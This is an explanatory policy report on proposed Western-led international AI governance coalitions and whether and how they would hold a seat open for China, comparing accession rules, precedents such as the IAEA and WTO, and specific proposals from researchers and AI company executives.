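# Western-First AI Coalitions That Hold a Seat Open for China

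## What does it mean to hold a seat open for China?

Researchers have proposed dozens of international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 such proposals. Any such body needs to settle who can join, and China is the hard case. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Leaving China out would put the second-largest AI power outside the body's rules, but if the body waits for both governments to agree, it might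 never start.

In some proposals, the United States and a few allies would write the rules and set up the organisation, and China could join later. For example, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine founding countries and would encourage China to join later. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.) The *founding club* is the small group that writes the rules. A *reserved seat* is a stated way for a named outsider to join later. The term is loose and covers anything from a sentence of welcome to a block of votes kept back from the founders.

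### Joining late

An international organisation usually begins with a treaty, and the states that negotiate and ratify it become its first members. A state that comes later joins by *accession*, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) defines as accepting an offer or opportunity to join a treaty that other states have already negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, so the newcomer becomes a full party to the treaty even though it did not help draft it.

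A treaty may open accession to all states or to a limited number. If it has no accession clause, a new state needs the agreement of the states that negotiated it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms* gives the condition as agreement by all the parties. A coalition that forgot to include an accession clause would therefore give each member a veto over China's entry, whatever its leaders had said in public.

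*Entry terms* are the conditions that a late joiner must meet. Founders can write them down in advance or, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does, bargain over them with each applicant. Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement, reprinted in *WTO provisions on accession* (2012), allows any state or separate customs territory to join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO". *WTO Accessions*, by the US Trade Representative's office, describes the process. The applicant writes a letter, and the members decide whether to form a working party to negotiate with it. The applicant then files a description of its trade regime, answers questions about it, and agrees to change whatever breaks WTO rules. Meanwhile, it negotiates with individual members over access to its markets. There is no fixed timetable, and applicants generally put WTO rules into effect before the working party has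 finished, and so before they are members. The WTO counts 38 members, including China, that have joined under Article XII.

The WTO's rules allow two-thirds of its members to approve an applicant's terms, but in practice they use *consensus admission*, under which any existing member can block a new one. According to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), consensus exists when no member present formally objects, and voting remains available as a fallback. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*, describes how the same member blocked an agreement on investment at successive General Council meetings between March 2024 and February 2025, joined by South Africa and Türkiye by the end. These countries and a few others also blocked a request from 66 members to add an agreement on electronic commerce. Those disputes were over new agreements,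 but an applicant for membership faces the same consensus rule.

### What the body would do

The value of a seat depends on what the organisation does. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) sets out a range of tasks, four of which matter most here.

An international body could set safety standards for AI developers and help governments apply them. Joining would give a country a say over future standards. A country that stayed out could ignore them unless members closed their markets to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could do this by restricting imports of AI from countries the body has not certified, much as they keep out flights from countries without certification from the international civil aviation body.

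Inspection is more intrusive. Inspectors might look for large data centres and check whether anyone was training a forbidden model in them. A seat would give China some assurance about what American companies were doing, but China would have to open its own facilities to inspectors. Ho and colleagues expect some states to fear both secret cheating by others and losing their own secrets to inspectors.

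The members could also build frontier models together. Each member would then own part of the project, with a share of the profits and some control over what the project builds. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* takes its precedent from Intelsat, the international organisation that states founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system.

Finally, a body could share access to AI models or computing power, perhaps as a reward for accepting its rules. China would probably want different things from such an arrangement than most countries would. It builds strong models, but US-led restrictions bar it from buying the most advanced AI chips, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Beijing would therefore value a seat that came with chips much more than one that came with access to American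 models.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Many AI proposals cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Under its Statute, the IAEA supports research, shares scientific information, sets safety standards and administers *safeguards*, the checks and controls meant to keep nuclear material and equipment out of weapons programmes. It applies safeguards to whatever it supplies, and to other nuclear activities when the states concerned ask for them. Ho and colleagues see a partial analogy between safeguards and the inspection of large data centres.

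The IAEA also shows how an organisation can admit latecomers without giving each member a veto. Its initial members were states that belonged to the United Nations or one of its specialised agencies, signed the Statute within ninety days of its opening, and ratified it. Any other state needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and the approval of the General Conference, and both must find it "able and willing" to carry out the obligations of membership. The Statute requires two-thirds majorities for the budget, amendments and the suspension of members, but not for admission, so a simple majority is enough. According to the IAEA (2025), the Board had 35 members and the General Conference 180, with one vote each. The Conference approved Timor-Leste in September 2026, and the country will become the 182nd member once it deposits its acceptance of the Statute, according to the Chinese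 news report *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (华声在线, 2026).

### Forms of a reserved seat

The weakest way to hold a seat open is to say in a speech or a treaty's preamble that China is welcome. This does not oblige the founders to do anything, even open talks or name their conditions, and if the treaty has no accession clause, each founder can still refuse to let China join.

A general accession clause, such as the WTO's Article XII, puts the possibility of entry into the treaty. It commits the founders to a procedure, but not to any terms, date or result. WTO members decide by consensus whether to form a working party on an application, so a single objection can stop the application before anyone has discussed its merits. Members also have reasons to bargain hard. For example, *WTO Accessions* lists wider markets for US exports among the US government's aims in these negotiations.

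*Observer status* lets a state attend meetings without a vote. Associate status, where an organisation offers it, also lets the state take part in some of the work and gives it some of the duties. Unlike an accession clause, either would oblige the founders to admit China to meetings, but neither would oblige them to make it a full member. Observer status therefore does not strictly rank above an accession clause, since it gives China more access at first but may give it no better claim to membership. WTO rules require observers, apart from the Holy See, to begin accession negotiations within five years, and the WTO granted Turkmenistan observer status in July 2020 on the understanding that it would apply for membership in that time. An AI body could instead require its founders to open negotiations with an observer by a fixed date.

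Entry criteria fixed in advance go further, because the founders can't make entry harder later without amending the treaty. How tightly the criteria bind them depends on the wording and on who judges whether a country qualifies. The IAEA's phrase "able and willing" gives its members wide discretion. Forethought's draft treaty has a more exact test, although it applies the test to decide which non-members deserve benefits, not which countries may join. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training) without the project's permission. It must also have refrained from cyber attacks and other aggression against members. Inspectors could in principle check the first condition by measurement, but the second is more open to dispute, and the project's members would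 vote on whether a country had met it.

The voting rule can matter as much as the admission criteria. If admission requires consensus, a single member can keep an applicant out. Under Forethought's draft, a country that will invest and obey the rules is admitted unless a two-thirds majority votes to exclude it. Founders who are serious about their offer to China would have good reason to prefer Forethought's rule.

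The strongest form sets aside votes or equity (shares of ownership), so the founders give up part of the organisation on the first day. Forethought would reserve 10% of the equity in its project for countries in good standing and let non-founders buy another 23% in stages, with governments' votes in proportion to their equity. None of this equity is earmarked for China, and the United States would keep 52%. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board instead gives seats on the next Board to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, so a technically powerful latecomer can join without winning an election if the sitting governors recognise its rank.

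Reserving a block of votes for China alone would be the most extreme way to hold a seat open. The drafters would have to decide whether those votes counted towards the total while the seat was empty. If they did, the founders would need larger majorities among themselves to pass anything until China joined. Otherwise, the reservation would not affect the founders' votes until then.

### Other ways to begin

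The founders could instead include China from the start. The closest example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which seated all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, though it is a forum for discussion. Forethought considers a UN-led AGI project more legitimate than a club of democracies and more likely to include China, but also less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. As a founder, China could refuse a clause before it entered the treaty, whereas if it joined later it would have to persuade the other members to reopen it.

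A club meant to keep China out for good might at first look just like one with a reserved seat, since Forethought's plan would also cut countries that are not in good standing out of AI-related trade. The difference is whether China could end its exclusion through its own actions. If the members' purpose is to stay ahead of China, nothing China does will satisfy them. The same question applies to Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI and chip supply chains, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026.

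Motives are often mixed, which makes the test harder to apply. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay for keeping US restrictions on chip sales to China. He also wrote that any global control over the pace of AI would require cooperation with China. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his remarks as a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported. An offer of later entry that comes with export controls may well draw similar criticism.

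Washington and Beijing might also make a deal first and let others join it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a proposal to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Such an arrangement could grow into a wider treaty, which America's allies would then join under rules they had not written.

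Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. China would therefore weigh any seat reserved for it elsewhere against a body it founded itself.

Whether such a seat could bring China in depends on three questions. Would China accept AI rules that it did not draft? What does its fifteen-year negotiation to join the WTO show about the concessions required of late entrants, and about China's willingness to make them? And would the founders keep their promise? They would make the offer while they wanted something from China, such as restraint in training frontier models, and might gain by withdrawing the offer once they had what they wanted. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and China's negotiators would recognize it.

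## Who proposes this, and what would China be offered?

Researchers have written the most detailed plans, one of which specifies percentages of votes. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have proposed the others in much less detail, in essays, in press briefings and at a lunch with heads of government. Nearly all the plans would have the United States lead, and most would reward members with chips or access to AI models. They differ most over China. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, would invite it by name, and an OpenAI executive has spoken of Chinese participation. In the other plans, China would either have to meet general conditions or have no way to join.

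### Chips in return for safety rules

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions by checking whether each country regulated its AI developers properly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) likens it to the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Members would close their markets to AI from uncertified countries, the same penalty that Ho and colleagues suggest. China's standing would then depend on its laws and how well it enforced them, and international inspectors might never need to enter a Chinese data centre.

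Later proposals rely more on chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) argues that the United States and its allies can decide who gets the hardware for training frontier AI because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes that they use this control to establish an agreement with three commitments. Members would hold frontier AI at home to common safety standards, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. A central organisation would issue the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and software.

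The United States and its democratic allies would found the club, but O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to comply. In an interview with Lawfare, O'Keefe hoped that the plan would benefit the founders and "anyone who wishes to join them". O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies. If not, China could regain access to advanced chips by adopting the safety rules, but a democracy requirement would keep China out unless it changed its political system.

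O'Keefe gives some reasons for not insisting on democracy. The dangers of AI cross political systems, and China has shown some openness to preventing an AI catastrophe. China is also trying to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the founders will have far less to threaten it with. Still, O'Keefe wants the developing countries that would receive AI's benefits to help shape the agreement from the beginning, but proposes nothing similar for China.

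Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, discusses in more detail what the West might accept. Belfield's International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries followed them. If China joined, it would be harder for either side to undercut the other's standards. But Belfield does not expect China to join, because of general antagonism between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. The agency would more likely consist of the United States and its allies.

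A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would support the agency. Its parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, but could reconsider once that country complied. Belfield argues that this would be less hostile to China than the export controls of the time, which cut off its access to advanced chips altogether. The agreement would at least give China a way to regain access.

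That route has a gap, however, because Belfield mostly makes chip imports conditional on taking part in the agency, but expects the agency to start without China and sets no terms for China to join. The paper's abstract gives a looser condition, requiring only that the agency has certified a country's regulatory regime. China could meet that condition without joining, if it let an agency run by its rivals monitor its data centres.

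Belfield also proposes a joint project to build frontier models, based on the programme that produced the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States would work with American and allied companies and with governments such as those of Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and would probably make the decisions after consulting them. Belfield rules out a seat for China more firmly here, because an adversary inside the project could steal its models. Instead, the partners could show China redacted risk assessments and test results, warn it of large training runs, and perhaps admit inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. This might ease China's fears, but China would have no say in what the project built. The project might in time also buy up all the newest chips, which would keep China behind.

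### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan for Forethought also has a US-led group building the models, but China could pay to join. The nine founders are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A small group of democracies would first form a coalition, then strike a deal with Washington, and then invite everyone else. The organisation would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would need its approval to train frontier models outside the project.

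MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to improve the chances that China will join, although the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produces about 90% of advanced AI chips by O'Keefe's count. China and the European Union could apply later, as could Taiwan, under the name Chinese Taipei. Belfield, by contrast, counts Taiwan among the partners from the start. MacAskill's omission of Taiwan is the only feature of any of these founding clubs intended to accommodate Beijing, and its drawback is that the founders would write the rules without the main chip producer. China itself is not a founder because MacAskill presumes that Washington would refuse.

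To become a member, China would have to buy equity and accept the limit on its own training runs. To exceed the limit, it would need the organisation's permission and would have to let outsiders verify that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. In return it would receive a share of the profits, votes, and a place on the board of governors if it held more than 1% of the investment. It could also buy frontier chips.

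If China instead stayed out but remained in good standing, it could trade in AI products and buy restricted access to the project's models, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get some of the reserved 10% of equity, half of which goes to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. China has roughly 17% of the world's people, so if every country qualified, it would receive about 0.9% of the equity for free. But the draft treaty gives only members the right to buy frontier chips.

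If China kept training frontier models on its own, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members. MacAskill would also ask chip-producing countries outside the project to promise not to supply countries in bad standing, which he says might include China and Russia.

MacAskill describes good standing in two ways. In the summary of the plan, a country qualifies if it agrees to stop training frontier models. In the draft treaty, good standing depends on past training runs, with no start date. Taken literally, the treaty could disqualify China because of a model that one of its companies trained before the organisation existed. If the founders wanted China to join, they would need the summary's wording.

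Some powers would stay with the founders however much China invested. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill includes these safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. China would have no switch and no part of the weights, although it would have more reason than most to fear a US seizure.

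The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's first one was. The members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China would have a reason to join early, because it could presumably then bargain over the permanent rules as an owner.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that the organisation does not currently plan to continue. The central idea, which the series states more bluntly than the draft treaty does, is that other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States would be in charge day to day.

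### How much China's votes would count

Votes follow equity, of which the United States has 52%. The plan gives "other founding members" 15%. That must be the joint share of all eight, because only then do the blocks add up to 100 with the 10% reserve and the 23% for sale:

52 + 15 + 10 + 23 = 100

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include when to deploy a model, what limits to set on its behaviour, and whether to amend the treaty.

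If China bought the whole 23%, it would still be about ten percentage points short of the more than 33.3% it would need to block a major decision. If every country in good standing also voted with China, together they would have 33%. The founders could still pass any major decision, because their 67% would be a third of a percentage point above the required two-thirds.

If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would have almost 1.9%, enough for any one of them to defeat a measure by siding with China's bloc. So even after China bought almost a quarter of the project, its best hope of influence would be to win over one of America's allies.

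The real position would probably be worse for China. Companies can buy some of the 23% too, although they get no votes. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that are merely in good standing may not have votes either. The draft also does not settle whether unsold equity counts towards the total. These details change the shares considerably:

| Situation | United States | Other founders | Countries in good standing | China |
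|---|---|---|---|---|
| China buys all 23%; all equity carries votes | 52.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 23.0% |
| China buys all 23%; the reserved 10% carries no votes | 57.8% | 16.7% | none | 25.6% |
| Nobody has bought any of the 23%, and it does not count; the reserved 10% carries votes | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | none |
| Nobody has bought any of the 23%, and it does not count; the reserved 10% carries no votes | 77.6% | 22.4% | none | none |

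Before any outsider has invested, then, the United States might have more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. A willing applicant gets in by default, because excluding one is a major decision. But if unsold equity does not count in votes, the United States could exclude China without any ally's support. It would keep that power until non-founding countries had bought more than 1% of the equity, or more than 11% if the reserved 10% carries no votes.

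MacAskill's summary requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to any major decision, a safeguard that the draft treaty lacks. Under this rule, the United States would need the votes of five other founders to keep China out, and any four founders could block them, so a Chinese negotiator would want the rule in the treaty.

Even so, the United States might be able to delay China. Non-founders would buy their equity in stages, and the timing of the sales is not on the list of major decisions, so it could presumably be set by a simple majority, which the United States has.

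### Anthropic's coalition of democracies

MacAskill's entry terms concern money, computing power and aggression against other countries. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would also judge countries by how they treat their own citizens. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called for an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped the adversaries would eventually choose the same bargain over continuing a contest they were losing.

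Amodei gave a fuller version in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that were "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet its standards. He writes that ideally the whole world would join.

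These standards would be hard for China to meet. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. For example, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk to analyse its citizens. Amodei writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but a government that accepted these conditions would give up some of its freedom to police its population. China would also be joining a defence arrangement created partly in response to its own rise.

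Amodei makes no offer to China by name. He mentions it as the target of export controls he wants to tighten. He also doesn't propose a timetable for new members, a vote on admission, or a body to decide whether a country has met the standards. This is a weak form of reserved seat, because the founders could interpret the conditions as they pleased.

Anthropic had offered China even less a month before, in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. The goal is for American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. To achieve this, Anthropic proposes stopping chip smuggling, closing off China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead, which would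 also give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance.

In this paper, China is a party to negotiate with and has no prospect of membership. Democracies would set the rules, and Anthropic names nothing China could do to get the chip controls lifted. The essay and the paper are compatible if the coalition first secures its lead and then admits China. But China would then be applying from its weakest position, after the coalition had spent years trying to weaken it.

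### OpenAI and the G7 lunch

OpenAI has been less consistent about China. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench their power and threaten other countries. He called for a US-led global coalition to keep them from taking the lead (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was more welcoming on 13 May 2026, the day President Trump landed in Beijing for a summit with Xi Jinping. Bloomberg reported from Lehane's briefing that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member (carried in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). "Member" is the reporter's word; in the quoted remarks, Lehane said that countries including China could "potentially participate". He suggested the IAEA as a model and thought the body might grow out of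 links between the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre and other countries' safety institutes. He did not specify terms of entry or a penalty for staying out. White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

Five weeks later, on 17 June, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had lunch with the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large Western-aligned economies, at Évian in France. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the participants were moving towards agreement on a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman told the leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Taken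 literally, both phrases exclude China. The wording may have been loose, though, since Altman was sitting next to the president of Egypt, a country few would call a democracy.

The reward for joining would be access to American models. Lehane said the United States would lead the process and that common standards could help countries keep their access, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The leaders had a new reason to care about access because five days earlier the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had switched them off worldwide to comply.

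Reports differ on whether the executives wanted to exclude China from the coalition or only from its chip trade. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei and Hassabis called for a coalition led by the United States, and that Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on a trade in chips and components that excluded China. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the executives wanted to exclude China from the coalition. Both accounts draw on CNBC's reporting from anonymous sources. The Next Web's narrower version is more likely to be right about Amodei, because in his essay he would deny chips to China but leave membership open to any country that meets the standards.

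The lunch ended without commitments. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. He also compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. China is a member of both the G20 and the Board, so Carney's comparison suggests a broader membership than Lehane's description does. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the leaders to accept the executives' proposal if governments and civil society also took part and the results were enforceable. An enforceable standard would matter more to China than a voluntary one, which it could more easily ignore.

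Altman proposed a US-led forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. It would establish standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI models, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This condition concerns conduct, so a country could meet it without being a democracy. Altman also cited the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to while they were building up their nuclear arsenals. SiliconANGLE doesn't report any offer to China or any demand to exclude it. A country that refused to take part would presumably not get the models, but this would be a mild penalty for China, which has strong models of its own.

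Hassabis followed in mid-July with a plan for a US-led standards body. AI companies would give it their new models 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found serious dangers, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis presented the body as a starting point for shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that China has no clear reason to heed an American body. A coordinated slowdown would be especially hard to sustain if Chinese companies carried on at full speed.

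The next day OpenAI published another post by its head of global affairs. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that American states should pass matching safety laws, that Congress should turn them into a national standard, and that the United States should then build an international framework on that standard. He wants the framework to rest on democratic values and quotes Altman's proposal with approval. He does not mention China.

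OpenAI could reconcile these statements by starting with democracies and admitting China later, but neither Lehane nor Altman has described such a sequence. Chinese officials trying to learn what OpenAI was proposing for them would find only one remark, made on the day a summit began, and no entry terms.

### The offers compared

The table leaves out Trager and colleagues' scheme, in which certification would matter more than membership. "None stated" means the proposal contains no such term.

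| Proposal | Founders or leader | Function | Offer to China | Entry terms | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe) | United States and democratic allies | Safety rules, shared benefits and export controls | No named offer; possible entry unless members must be democracies | Adopt the common rules | No advanced chips; limits on cloud computing and high-risk models |
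| AI agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | United States and allies, probably without China | Safeguards, monitoring and control of chip exports | A way to regain advanced chips | Compliance with the agency's safeguards, and perhaps participation in it | No large purchases of the newest chips |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | United States and allies, including Taiwan | Building frontier models | Information and perhaps inspections, but no seat | None stated | Continued chip restrictions |
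| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine countries, without Taiwan | Building AGI | Invitation by name as a non-founder | Buy equity, limit training and obey the rules | Loss of AI-related trade, unless in good standing |
| Lehane's remarks, May 2026 (Claims Journal) | United States | Safety standards, on the IAEA model | Possible participation, by name | None stated | None stated |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 (SiliconANGLE) | United States | Standards, risk analysis and access to AI | No named offer | Take part and follow the rules | No access through the forum |
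| OpenAI's post, July 2026 (Lehane) | United States | International framework based on democratic values | No mention | None stated | None stated |
| *2028* (Anthropic) | United States and allies | Keeping a lead of 12 to 24 months | Safety talks, but no seat | None stated | Tighter chip controls, with no stated way to end them |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) | Democracies | Shared chips, safety rules and mutual defence | No named offer; open in principle to any country that qualifies | Meet the coalition's standards, including on repression | No chips or chipmaking equipment |
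| Hassabis's standards body (ITPro) | United States | Testing models before launch | No named offer | None stated | None stated |

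## Why start without China, and what could go wrong?

The case for starting without China begins with MacAskill's presumption that the United States would refuse to have it as a co-founder. A group without China could also start sooner, and it might keep its secrets better, write stricter rules and bargain with China from a stronger position.

American politicians might plausibly refuse to accept China as a founder, but they would probably not welcome it as a later applicant either, and by then the United States would have a vote on the application. Something would have to change before China could join. China might open its data centres to inspectors, which would give sceptics in Washington evidence they lack today. Or the founders' lead might grow until admitting China seemed safe, in which case China could do nothing to speed up its own entry.

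### Speed, secrets and leverage

International standard-setting is slow, and AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues suggest that broad membership may matter most where a body needs long-term consensus, and that smaller groups of either frontier AI states or aligned states with relevant expertise may have to deal with urgent risks first. China is a frontier AI state but is not aligned with the United States, so the need for speed is a reason to start with a small group, though not necessarily a Western one. The United States and China alone would be a smaller group than a Western coalition of nine governments. But rivals have to agree on ways to check up on each other, and such talks often fail. Ho and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example.

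How much secrecy matters depends on what the body does. Belfield would keep China out of a joint project to build frontier models because a rival inside it could steal them. A body that writes testing standards has far fewer secrets to lose. Inspectors would see many secrets, but governments most need inspections of the countries they trust least, and if only allies joined, the inspectors would be checking data centres that gave members little cause for worry.

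The founders' best bargaining asset is their control over the supply of advanced chips. The United States already restricts sales to China, so China would lose few additional chips by refusing to join. The founders could still offer to restore China's access if it joins. But that offer loses value as Chinese chipmakers improve, so waiting to negotiate may weaken the founders' position.

### Admitting the keenest states first

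*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) observes that international organisations usually grow, and that many start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Political scientists had written little about whom such organisations admit, in what order and how quickly. Downs and his co-authors argue that starting small can be a rational choice, because admitting states in sequence can produce deeper cooperation than starting with everyone. Deeper cooperation means rules that require governments to do more than they would have done anyway.

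The order in which states join can affect how strict a rule they agree on, as an invented example shows. Suppose four states are negotiating a limit on AI training, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (the strictest). Their preferred levels are 9, 8, 7 and 3, and each state likes a rule less the further it is from its own preference. If all four must agree, the state that prefers 3 will refuse anything stricter than 6, because it would rather have no rule. If the other three start alone, they can settle on 8.

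The fourth state can then accept the rule or stay out, and it will stay out unless membership brings some other benefit or its own preference rises above 4. If it joins and the members decide by consensus, it cannot bring the rule back down to 6, because the others would refuse. The early members therefore keep the stricter rule by controlling the order of entry.

Starting without China makes sense only if the rule is worth having while China is outside. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities would protect users of the members' models even if Chinese developers ignored them. A limit on training is different, because developers who ignored it might then build the most capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch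 up in about six months. A Western coalition that stopped training at the frontier would have roughly that long to bring China in.

AI rules also go out of date. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting frontier development, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed limit on computation would after three years allow models as capable as those that once needed 27 times the limit. If China joined a body that worked by consensus, it could not raise the limit on its own, but it could block any reduction, which would have much the same effect.

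It is not clear that China is among the countries that want the loosest AI rules. If Beijing objects mainly to American control of the rules, waiting for it to want stricter ones will not help bring it into the coalition.

### Penalties that enlarge a club

In the example, the fourth state needed another reason to join. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) studied the effect of penalising outsiders. Climate agreements suffer from *free-riding* because each country pays for its own emission cuts while the benefits spread across the world, so each does best by leaving the cuts to others. Members of Nordhaus's club would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon was emitted in making them.

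Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modelled four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At a minimum price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff at most of the rates he tried, and even a 10% tariff did not bring in all of them.

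In one of his examples, all the other high-income countries have joined at $25 and the United States has to decide. If it joins, it spends $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoids $10.7 billion of climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If it stays out, it spends $0.3 billion and avoids $7.3 billion of damage, largely because other countries cut their emissions. A 4% tariff on imports from non-members reverses the choice, because the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion from the tariff if it joined.

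| Annual effect on the United States | Joins | Stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% tariff | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Much of that advantage comes from tariffs on countries outside the club, so it shrinks as the club grows. The last country to join gains only relief from those tariffs, because no countries remain outside to tax. If America's allies had already joined an AI club, China would be close to that position.

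Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes that governments change trade law to forbid retaliation. China is a large enough market and supplier to make that assumption doubtful. In his model, the penalty is a small tariff that benefits the countries imposing it, so members are happy to keep it. Chip controls, by contrast, reduce sales for members' own companies, which gives each member a reason to relax them. Nordhaus similarly notes that most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them.

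The result at $100 is probably the most relevant to AI. The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, but the trade penalty does not, so a tariff that can enforce a mild rule cannot enforce a demanding one. Asking China to adopt common safety tests might be like asking for a $25 carbon price. Asking it to stop training frontier models would be more like asking for $100 or much more, since China would be giving up an industry it considers strategic. Founders who wanted both a strict limit and Chinese membership would need a much heavier penalty or a generous offer.

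A generous offer can make a coalition unstable if it involves payments between members, which is why Nordhaus excludes them. Suppose three members share 300 units equally and decide by majority. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. An AI project that shared its profits would need to protect each member's share from such votes, and China would have particular reason to worry about being outvoted.

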